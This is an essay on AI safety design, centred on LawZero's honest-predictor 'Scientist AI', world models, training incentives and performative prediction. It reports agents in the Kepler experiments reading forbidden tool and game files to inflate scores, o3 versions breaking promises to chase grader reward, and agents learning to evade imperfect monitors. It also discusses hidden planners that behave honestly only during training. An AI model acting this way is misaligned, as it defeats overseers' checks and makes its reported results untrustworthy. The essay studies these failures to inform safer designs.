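Even an honest predictor with a well-chosen target can become part of an agent. Suppose the reservoir's operators want it full on 1 June. A short program asks the predictor, for each gate setting, how likely the reservoir is to be full on that date if the gate stays at that setting this week. The answers are 0.90 for shut, 0.70 for half open and 0.40 for fully open. The program then chooses

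the action a with the largest P(goal | a, current situation),

and keeps the gate shut. The predictor has answered three questions and has no stake in the result. But the whole system selects its action for what the action will bring about, so the whole system is an agent.

This agent also ignored the danger of a flood, because nobody asked about it. Say the flood probabilities are 0.05 for shut, 0.015 for half open and 0.001 for fully open. With one more line, the program can reject any setting with a flood probability above 0.02, and it then chooses half open. People can read both the goal and the limit, which they couldn't do with a trained policy. But the program checks only for harms that somebody has named. An honest predictor will give a harmful plan a high probability of success if the plan would achieve the goal.

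Jaan Tallinn's "master" program, which queries a tool about what to do and then does it, works similarly. Yoshua Bengio accepted the point in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He explained that developers can use an honest predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and that "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that people had raised this as a criticism of the design, but Bengio intends to make use of it. He plans to use the predictor as a guardrail first, and then to build an agent from the same principles, which he thinks can keep the predictor's safety guarantees.

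So calling a predictor non-agentic describes only one component of the system. The predictor's share of the decision depends on how the program queries it. With three gate settings, the program can list every option, and even a week of daily settings gives only 3⁷ = 2,187 plans. But larger problems have too many plans to list, as Yudkowsky argued, so something has to propose a few. If the predictor is used to predict what an expert engineer would do next, its output is an action, and it is a policy for that query.

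### World models and policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy, or a set of action values, directly from experience. A model-based method learns a world model, or is given one, and uses it to choose actions.

Model predictive control is a common model-based technique. At each step, a program uses the world model to simulate many sequences of actions and finds the one expected to end closest to the goal. It carries out only the first action, observes what happens, and plans again. The goal is kept outside the world model, a separation that safety researchers want, so the operators could switch from "full by June" to "low before the storms" without retraining anything.

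But a world model can also serve as a simulator for training a policy. As Zhu explains, the trained policy can then choose actions directly, without planning each time. It acts faster, but people no longer have a planner and a stated goal to inspect. A system trained with a world model can therefore have no readable decision rule when it is used.

The world model also has to take the action as an input. Suppose the reservoir's records cover 100 stormy days. The operators opened the gate on 95 of them, with no floods, and left it shut on the other five, with one flood. A model trained to predict what happens next, without the gate's position as an input, would estimate the chance of a flood at 1 in 100. A rule that took this as the risk of leaving the gate shut would keep it shut. But the recorded flood rate with the gate shut was 1 in 5. Even that figure might be too low if the operators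 left the gate shut only when they had unrecorded reasons to think it safe.

One network can also learn both jobs. For a given history and task, the probability of an action and its result together is

P(action, result) = P(action) × P(result | action).

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. Zhu describes "world-action models", which learn the two jointly. Language models can do something similar, because their training text contains both decisions and consequences. For example, a language model is likely to continue "With the river rising, the operator decided to" with an action and "After a night with the gate shut, the water had" with a result.

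In such a network, the line between estimating and deciding lies in the surrounding program's queries. The operators can limit these queries to results, but the network can still produce actions, and any later training that rewards its actions may also change its forecasts.

### Models that need not describe the world

The most direct way to train a world model is to have it predict the next observation, such as the next reading or video frame. People can then compare its predictions with what happened. But the network uses much of its capacity on irrelevant details, such as the clouds in a video of the reservoir.

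*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero converts the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a possible move, it calculates the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also estimates, from each hidden state, how well the game will go and which moves look promising. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move.

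MuZero's training compares only the predicted rewards, values and moves with those from actual play and search. A hidden state doesn't have to match the board, or even contain enough information to redraw it. In the paper's words, "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without the rules that AlphaZero had. Across 57 Atari games, its median score relative to human players was 2,041%, against 1,921% for the best earlier system.

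*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero in terms of value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same values for a chosen set of policies, even if it predicts events wrongly. For example, two streams with flows of 30 and 10 feed the reservoir, and the cost of a flood depends only on the total. A model that swaps the two flows still gives the right cost for every gate setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct about value even when it is wrong about observations. The error becomes harmful if the operators want to protect a campsite beside one of the streams, because the risk there depends on that stream's flow and not just the total.

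In practice, MuZero's model isn't reliably value-equivalent either. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each learned model predicted with the real ones. The predictions became less accurate the more the evaluated policy differed from the one that gathered the training data. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favours moves the system already rates as promising, where the model is more accurate.

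A model that vetoes other systems' plans has to be accurate about plans it would never have chosen. MuZero has a separate search program, as the proposal to split estimates from decisions would require. But the search uses the network's learned values and suggested moves, so most of the decision is still made inside the network.

### What a capable agent must contain

MuZero learns to maximize one score in each game, but an agent that can pursue many different goals must learn more about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can extract an accurate world model from its choices, however its developers trained it.

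The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities stay fixed, the agent sees its state completely, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. For every goal made of up to n successive steps, where n is more than 1, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the extracted estimate is then wrong by at most

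√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

The proof extracts this information by making the agent bet. For example, suppose a gate jams on 20% of attempts. The agent will try it 100 times, but must first press one of two buttons. The left button wins if the gate jams at most k times, and the right button wins if it jams more than k times. A good agent presses right when k = 10 and left when k = 30. It switches at around k = 20, which reveals that the gate jams about 20 times in 100 without the agent having to state a probability.

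Richens and colleagues also tried extracting a model from agents that broke the assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The extracted model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

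*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extension requires δ to be below one half and relies on goals about the true state of the world, which the agent might achieve without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

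The assumption that every state can be reached from every other excludes permanent harm, such as a death. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With the same n and δ, an event with a probability of 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.005, nearly five times its probability. This limits how much the theorem can help with guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for verifying an AI's behaviour against a world model, although Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could be used this way.

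The theorem starts with a policy that already pursues goals and recovers the probabilities from it. Even if every capable agent contains a world model, it doesn't follow that every good world model contains an agent. Getting an agent from a world model requires a goal, and a table of probabilities doesn't include one. A planner trying to prevent a flood and a planner trying to cause one could use the same table of river flows and gate failures. The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent uses its world model to plan.

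This is less reassuring than supporters of pure predictors might hope. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective, without further contact with the environment. Someone who has the model needs only a goal and enough computing power to search for a policy.

### A world model that people can read

The world models so far have been networks. People can test their predictions but can't easily read their reasoning. The system in *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) instead uses ordinary program code as its world model. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games with no stated rules or aims. A language model explores a game and writes a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action. The model is instructed to test this program against every recorded move before planning with it.

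The language model then sends its plan to the game through a tool that makes a prediction before each move. If a prediction is wrong, the tool cancels the rest of the plan and records the counterexample. In the table's terms, the line between estimates and decisions is at the result of each action. A person can read the code to see what the system assumes about events such as a block hitting a wall.

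Kepler scored the maximum of 100 on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, and 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from final replays, after development on the same games, and they don't show that the readable model helped. Wu cites a much simpler setup that reached 96.2 using the standard Claude Code program with an 11-line prompt. Wu's own comparison failed because all six agents meant to work without Kepler's tools found them on the disk and used them.

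The safeguard can't stop a plan if the world model makes no predictions. The code may leave parts of the grid unpredicted, which is sensible for things like a score display. But if it predicts nothing, the tool labels the move "UNVERIFIED" and carries it out. If the code crashes, the tool gives a warning and still carries out the move.

Blocking every unpredicted move would close the gap, but the language model learns the rules partly by trying moves it can't yet predict. Trying such moves is acceptable in a game that can be restarted, but not at a dam.

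A readable model can also fit past data and still lack an important rule. In one game, according to the language model's notes, its code reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 moves, or 99.7%. The language model searched about 410 million possible solutions to the last level and found none that worked. After Wu let it see the frames of the game's animations, it identified a rule about how objects were deflected and then solved the level.

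The language model still decides what to put in the world model and which plan to send. Wu told it to act only through the tool, but did not block its access to other files on the computer. In one run, the agent read the game's source code and scored 100 without modelling the game. A clean rerun scored 46.91. Wu then moved the game files out of the agents' working folders and began flagging any recorded access to them, but the agents could still read the files.

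## Training a predictor that gains nothing from what its answers cause

A model that outputs only a flood probability still influences the reservoir through the gate rule. Whether its estimates come to serve some aim depends on how engineers train it. Even if nobody programs in an aim, the model might acquire one when engineers train it to imitate people who have aims, reward it for answers people like, or select it based on results that its own answers influence.

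### How an estimator could acquire aims

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate. A model trained on their text learns how they pursue goals as well as facts about the world. Suppose much of the writing about a reservoir comes from an irrigation company that wants it full and plays down the risk of floods. A model that continues such text will tend to play down the risk too. Fornasiere and colleagues don't consider a pure text predictor goal-directed, since it only matches patterns in its data. But they think developers can easily make it goal-directed with further training, or with a program that gives it a goal.

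Companies usually train language models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the reservoir's operators dislike false alarms, they may rate reassuring forecasts higher, and training then makes such forecasts more common. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes flattery as the mild result of this pressure and lists deception and resistance to shutdown as possible severe results.

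Selection on results can create an aim even when engineers reward nothing but accuracy. Suppose they try several flood models at the real reservoir and keep the one with the smallest squared error, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. On a day when the chance of a flood with the gate shut is 0.01, an honest model outputs 0.01 and the gate stays shut. Its expected squared error is

0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099.

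A second model outputs 0.021, just above the threshold of 0.02. The gate opens, which prevents any flood, so the squared error is 0.021², or about 0.0004. The engineers keep the second model. It exaggerates the danger and wastes water, but it looks more accurate because its answers make the outcome easier to predict.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could take a larger reward immediately or a smaller one that improved its situation at the next step. Its training objective counted only the immediate reward, so it should always have taken the larger one. They then added population-based training, which regularly replaces weak learners with copies of stronger ones. Learners now often chose the smaller reward, because this procedure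 compared performance over many steps and so favoured learners that had improved their later situation. Moving learners between copies of the environment reduced the effect, since a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made. The tests were simple, but they showed that an incentive missing from the stated objective can enter through how engineers choose between models.

### Reward-seeking in language models

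Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as writing programs that pass tests, also selects models on results, as scored by an automated process called a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn reward-seeking, which means pursuing the grader's score instead of what their developers want. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

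The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewards completion and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

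Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as the use of double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little during training. So the models seem to have become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to whatever they had read.

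This may not happen to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in an attempt to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

One explanation for reward-seeking is that training can spread a trait that nobody rewards directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. For example, suppose that a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest 50%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that reasons about the grader rises to

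(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%

after one round, and to about 61% after ten.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over ten tasks, a habit that helps on only one task gets 1,000 chances to earn reward. With a thousand tasks it gets ten, whereas working out what the grader rewards might help in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Companies that broaden their training to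 make models more reliable may therefore also encourage reward-seeking.

Penalizing bad behaviour may not solve the problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns 10 for succeeding and loses 15 for getting caught. It succeeds 40% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% if it doesn't, so obeying earns 4 on average. Breaking the rule earns 9 − 3 = 6 if the monitor catches 20% of violations, but only 3 if it catches 40%. But training also rewards the agent for evading the monitor, and once the catch rate falls below a third, breaking the rule again earns more than obeying. Baum argues that under a safe method, more training should make a model safer.

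### From a pile of text to a probability

LawZero intends its *Scientist AI*, a predictor trained only to explain data, to gain nothing from what its answers cause. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor starts as a network with random weights rather than as an existing language model, because the safety argument requires training on labelled data only.

The labelling step treats instrument readings, program outputs and proven statements as observations. It turns nearly everything else into a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. For example, "The seal is sound" in a contractor's report becomes "the contractor wrote in March that the seal is sound", which is true even if the seal leaks. Likewise, "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that somebody said it.

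The predictor then treats the truth of each claim as a hidden variable that it must infer. Suppose that one in five similar seals leaks. The contractor writes "sound" in 95% of cases when a seal is sound and in 80% when it leaks, so a report of "sound" lowers the chance of a leak only from 0.20 to 0.17. Then a gauge below the dam shows a flow that is ten times as likely if the seal leaks as if it is sound. This raises the chance of a leak to 0.68, leaving a 0.32 chance that the seal is sound. But if the contractor's reports depend only on the state of the seal, there is still a 0.85 chance that the next one will say "sound". A model that imitates reports would probably answer "sound", while the Scientist AI predictor should give a probability of 0.32 that the seal is sound and 0.85 that the next report will say it is.

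The training target for all such questions is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining some starting beliefs with the evidence. In symbols,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and P_0 stands for the starting beliefs, which favour simpler explanations. Training should bring the predictor's answer, Q(y | x), close to P_n(y | x). Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the evidence and not on what they will cause. It can still be wrong if the evidence is thin or misleading.

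Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, because it would require considering every possible explanation of the data. A second learned model, the *Explainer*, therefore proposes a few hidden statements that may matter. For a flood forecast, it might propose "the snow upstream is melting". If the predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and the chance of a flood is 0.12 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false, the answer is

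0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.05.

People can read the proposed statements along with the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues hold the Explainer, which they call the generator, to a lower safety standard than the predictor. They say it can offer misleading arguments as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally. If the predictor's probabilities were perfect, the choice of statements would not change the answer, but an imperfect predictor's answer could depend on whether the Explainer mentions the snow.

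The guardrail compares the predicted chance of a specified harm with and without the answer. It makes the comparison in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. If releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.003, the log-odds rise by 1.10. An equal rise in probability, from 0.510 to 0.512, raises the log-odds by only 0.008. If the limit on the rise in log-odds is 0.5, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second. The guardrail relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks, so it depends heavily on that predictor's honesty.

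### What consequence-invariant training forbids

In *consequence-invariant training*, the real-world effects of a model's answers never influence which model is selected. The objective, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the choice between versions saved during training must not favour or penalize a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted, or merely wanted.

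This forbids ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes, the contest between flood models at the real reservoir, and training a predictor to give answers that reduce floods, however good that aim sounds. It allows training a predictor to forecast floods, or to forecast what operators will do after reading a forecast. To forecast what operators will do, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the system gave each of many different answers, but they admit that getting accurate replies is an open problem. These questions matter most for self-fulfilling answers, where the forecast changes the event.

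Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Suppose East Town and West Town are alike in every way that matters to the data, so their futures are equally likely. If we swap the two towns in all future events and in the predictor's answers, consequence-invariant training has to treat the original predictor and the swapped one alike. Scoring predictors only on how well they explain past data would meet this requirement, but rewarding them for keeping East Town dry would not, because the swap would change their scores.

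If East Town is on a hill and West Town is beside the river, there may be no such swap. The protection is stronger when more such swaps exist, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat and do not analyze. In their example, the published predictions influence a number that moves up or down at random. A predictor that fully respects the symmetry can't steer the number towards a target on one side of zero, but it can still steer it towards zero. Bengio and colleagues also consider the mathematical condition hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relationship to the plain rule for future work.

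The plain rule is easier to audit because people can read the training code, but reading the code for a single run would not be enough. If a company trained ten predictors by the rule and kept the one whose forecasts had pleased its customers most, it would restore the incentive that the rule removes, much as the outer procedure did in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's experiment.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

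Even if the target is harmless, training could stop at a dangerous predictor on the way. Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Because nobody knows the true probabilities, they use P_n to judge this. Their main theorem states that, at any step of training,

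P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The networks that random initialization could produce can be grouped into bands with nearly the same loss, a measure of how far a network's answers are from P_n. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad limits the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

For example, suppose there are two bands, with dangerous fractions of one in a million and four in a million. R_shell is then 0.000004. If training can make these fractions at most 50 times larger, the bound is

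50 × 0.000004 = 0.0002.

If training ends in the first band 90% of the time and in the second 10% of the time, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.000065. The theorem replaces this average with its worst case, so the proof takes only a few lines.

The bound is useful if the product is small. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is also a trillion, the product is 1, and the bound rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. If R_shell is one in a thousand, even a C_bad of 10 leaves a chance of up to 1%, which is far too high if H is a catastrophe.

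Formally, the theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, which is a weak condition. If at least one network in a trillion is dangerous in every band that has any, then C_bad need not exceed a trillion, since no fraction can grow past 1. So almost all of the safety argument depends on how small the two factors are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They support the other main premises to different degrees:

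| Premise or result | Support |
|---|---|
| The ideal Bayesian answers are consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell is small | Argued, with a proof of rarity for one idealized geometry |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| Training brings the predictor close to P_n | Assumed, given enough computing power |
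| Questions about facts keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The guardrail would be safe if it used P_n itself | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

The last premise is easy to overlook. The guardrail judges one answer at a time, but a thousand answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot. Someone would have to show how the risks combine before choosing a limit for each answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest a fixed limit or a running risk budget, but leave the details for later.

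The paper also gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach P_n, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses P_n. This argument doesn't depend on either factor, but it provides little information about any network people could train on a limited budget.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because causing a great harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm a group of users. The harm might require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users, which is 10,000 errors. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

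0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They describe the numbers as illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But this fraction is so small because the example treats the errors as independent. Suppose instead that one network in a million has a single flaw, such as judging every flattering reply to be harmless, and that flaw causes all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction is then at least one in a million, so with a C_bad of 1,000, the bound is at least 0.001.

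LawZero's reply is a geometric argument. A predictor can answer an enormous number of questions, and networks with the same loss can spread their errors among them in many ways. If a network spreads its errors evenly over a million questions, the 100 that matter for a particular harm receive on average only one ten-thousandth of the total. Bengio and colleagues prove that larger concentrations are very rare when every direction of error is equally likely. For real networks, they assume a similar result and write the bound within a band as

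exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of possible questions, and Ψ measures how strongly geometry makes the dangerous pattern rare. K measures how well the information available to training happens to point towards dangerous networks. K_μ covers any bias in the random starting weights, and N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. If d is a million, Ψ is 0.001 and the other terms add up to 200, the bound is e^−800, or about 10^−347. If Ψ is 0.0001 instead, the exponent is 200 − 100 = 100, and the bound is too large to rule anything out.

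Whether Ψ stays large depends on how the errors relate to the network's structure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if dangerous errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the network that hardly affect its loss. The flattery flaw could lie along one of these directions. Because a network uses the same internal features to answer many questions, we have little reason to expect its errors to spread evenly.

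Dangerous errors might also go unnoticed because they concern rare questions. Suppose P_n gives a hazard a probability of 0.05 and the predictor answers 0.01. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of loss, the penalty for this error is about 0.04. If such questions make up one in 10,000 of those used in training, the error raises the average loss by only 0.000004. LawZero would therefore require questions about the specified harm to make up at least a fixed share of the training. If that share were 10%, the rise would be 1,000 times as large. This requirement is sensible, but P_n can't be looked up for a disaster that has never happened. Training has to penalize inconsistency between the predictor's beliefs instead, and a consistent error could survive that.

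To test part of the argument, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim even if it found none. R_shell is also defined by networks with random weights. Hardly any of those would predict as well as a trained network, so researchers would need indirect ways to sample the few that would.

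### A planner inside the predictor

A network that contained a simple planner wouldn't need to learn 10,000 errors separately. The planner could work out whether an answer would help achieve some goal and, if so, understate the harm. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour already has to represent planning to some extent. It would still need a goal of its own and a connection from that goal to its answers. Both might take little extra machinery, in which case dangerous networks would be far more common than one would estimate by counting separate errors.

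Bengio and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the bound covers dangerous predictors whatever causes their errors. That is correct, but it means that planners count towards R_shell. If planners are common, the theorem still applies, but R_shell is large and the bound is not reassuring.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a planner would be hard to hide, because its reasoning should appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could read it. If the predictor gave harmless-looking explanations instead, it would have to keep its probabilities consistent with one another or incur a higher loss. These checks would help most with reasoning that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting a model's knowledge.

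The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which the paper considers a further obstacle to long schemes. But copies of the same planner could coordinate without memory if each reached the same conclusion about what to do.

LawZero's strongest reply is that training doesn't favor connecting a planner to the answers. An agent trained on outcomes gets more reward when its plans succeed, whereas the Scientist AI predictor gets none when floods happen or when people believe its forecasts, and every false estimate moves it away from the target. A planner would only add error unless it somehow improved the predictions. This is a good reason to expect less scheming than from a model trained on outcomes, but it doesn't establish a figure as low as one in a billion, because an accidental planner that lied only on rare questions would lose very little accuracy.

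LawZero proposes a test for this too. Researchers could compare networks with similar losses and check whether anything visible to the training procedure, such as the size of its updates, predicts which ones show a measurable proxy for danger. If something does, K may be large, because training could concentrate on dangerous networks by accident.

### Whether anyone can build the labelling step

Marking all human writing as claims would be easy, but finding enough observations to give questions about facts a reliable meaning is harder. A temperature read directly from a sensor counts as an observation, but the same temperature in a journal article is a claim by its authors. Outside mathematics and the experimental sciences, nearly all the data would be claims.

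A predictor might then learn the wrong meaning for "the seal is sound". It could take the statement to mean that most engineers would agree the seal is sound, which might explain the reports almost as well. The two meanings lead to different answers when experts share a mistake, which is when honest answers are most valuable.

Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider the truth of every claim it tries to explain, so training gives the predictor practice with factual questions in every subject. They expect the predictor to learn to read a claim as being about the facts rather than about what people say, because one fact can explain many kinds of evidence. A leaking seal explains a contractor's evasive report, a neighbour's complaint and a gauge reading, while a theory about what engineers say explains only the report. This seems plausible for seals but is less convincing for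 subjects where few people take measurements. In those subjects, the design relies on the predictor being uncertain.

The labelling program will also make mistakes, such as recording a forged sensor reading as an observation. LawZero plans to check the quality of the data and have the predictor express more uncertainty or withhold answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the predictor's understanding with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. They say their assumptions about meaning should be tested in any real implementation.

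### Results so far, and what the argument excludes

The safety paper reports no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's public research list included no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor either, though it also left out the safety paper, so it may be incomplete. The list did include an experiment that tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, not the Scientist AI design. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal calculations, often with perfect accuracy. Some could learn to distinguish dropout, a disturbance that developers sometimes use in training, from another kind of noise. The researchers discuss whether this could let a model recognize that it is in training. If it could, a hidden planner could answer honestly during training and change its answers afterward.

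As an intermediate step, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on labelled data with the Scientist AI objective. This would be easier than starting from random weights and could show whether the method improves honesty or accuracy. It wouldn't fully test the safety bound, because the model would start with whatever habits it had learned from imitating people.

LawZero says the design has "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper supports the narrower claim that moving towards the Bayesian target should make answers both more accurate and less manipulative. Bengio and colleagues treat competitive performance as a separate question, and whether anyone uses the design may depend on it.

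Besides honest mistakes and agents built on the predictor, the argument excludes deliberate misuse, malicious queries, tampering with the data or starting beliefs, and interactions between several predictors. It also takes the harmful event H as given. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing H well is very difficult, and that writing a definition that withstands a system searching for loopholes might amount to solving the alignment problem. They argue that H can be imperfect here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training never pushes the predictor to exploit gaps in H. But the guardrail won't withhold an answer because of a harm that H leaves out.

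## Asking questions when the answer changes the outcome

LawZero wants a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers. Its answers would still have effects, which can make it unclear what a correct answer would be. Suppose a water company publishes the chance that its town will run short of water this week. If the forecast is alarming, residents who read it fill their bathtubs and tanks, which makes a shortage more likely. The forecast is a *performative prediction*, meaning it changes the chance of what it predicts.

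*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) explains that such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-negating. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can cause the default. A hospital that expects a patient to be readmitted soon after discharge may arrange a follow-up visit, which can prevent the readmission.

A *self-consistent answer* is a prediction that is still correct after people have read it and reacted to it. Some questions have no such answer. Suppose the reservoir's operators had asked for the chance of a flood today, with a rule that opens the gate if the answer is above 0.02. Any answer above 0.02 opens the gate, and the chance drops to 0. Any other answer leaves the gate shut, and the chance is 0.05, so no answer is correct. The operators avoided this problem by asking for the chance of a flood *if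 the gate stays shut*, which doesn't depend on how the rule responds.

### A scoring rule that rewards a false answer

At the water company, suppose that announcing a shortage probability of p makes the actual probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The self-consistent answer satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so p = 0.5.

Suppose the company grades its forecasts by squared error, as in the contest between flood models. This is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading probabilities under which honest reporting scores best, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Here the report does affect it. If q is the real chance after the announcement, the expected loss is

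q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

| Announced probability | Real chance afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The only self-consistent answer has the highest loss. Answers of 0 and 1 are both false, since a shortage is neither impossible nor certain, but both score better. They also score equally well, although the town would much rather have the 20% chance of a shortage that results from announcing 0 than the 80% chance that results from announcing 1.

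The formula is equivalent to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the real chance. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but the event is then a coin toss, so the loss is 0.25. A forecast of 1 is wrong, which adds 0.04, but it makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the first term to 0.16. The total loss is then 0.20, so a predictor selected for low loss would forecast 1 rather than 0.5.

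*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyzes cases in which the real probability moves some fraction of the way from its original value towards the announced one. Under squared error, the best-scoring announcement is always 0 or 1 once that fraction exceeds one half, as it does for the water company, where it is 0.6. Weaker influence leads to milder exaggeration. If the original probability is 0.7 and the fraction is 0.2, the best announcement is about 0.77, and the real probability becomes about 0.71.

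Chan's remedy is to pay forecasters a fixed amount and penalize them when an audit finds that they misreported. This might work for a human expert on a salary. But as Chan acknowledges, it isn't clear how to penalize an algorithm this way, and the audit works only if someone can find out how far the forecast was from the truth.

### How large the error can be

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the water company's problem is the normal case. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one answer is self-consistent but another scores better. If people's reactions are picked at random from a broad class of smooth ones, an answer strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both self-consistent and the best-scoring answer.

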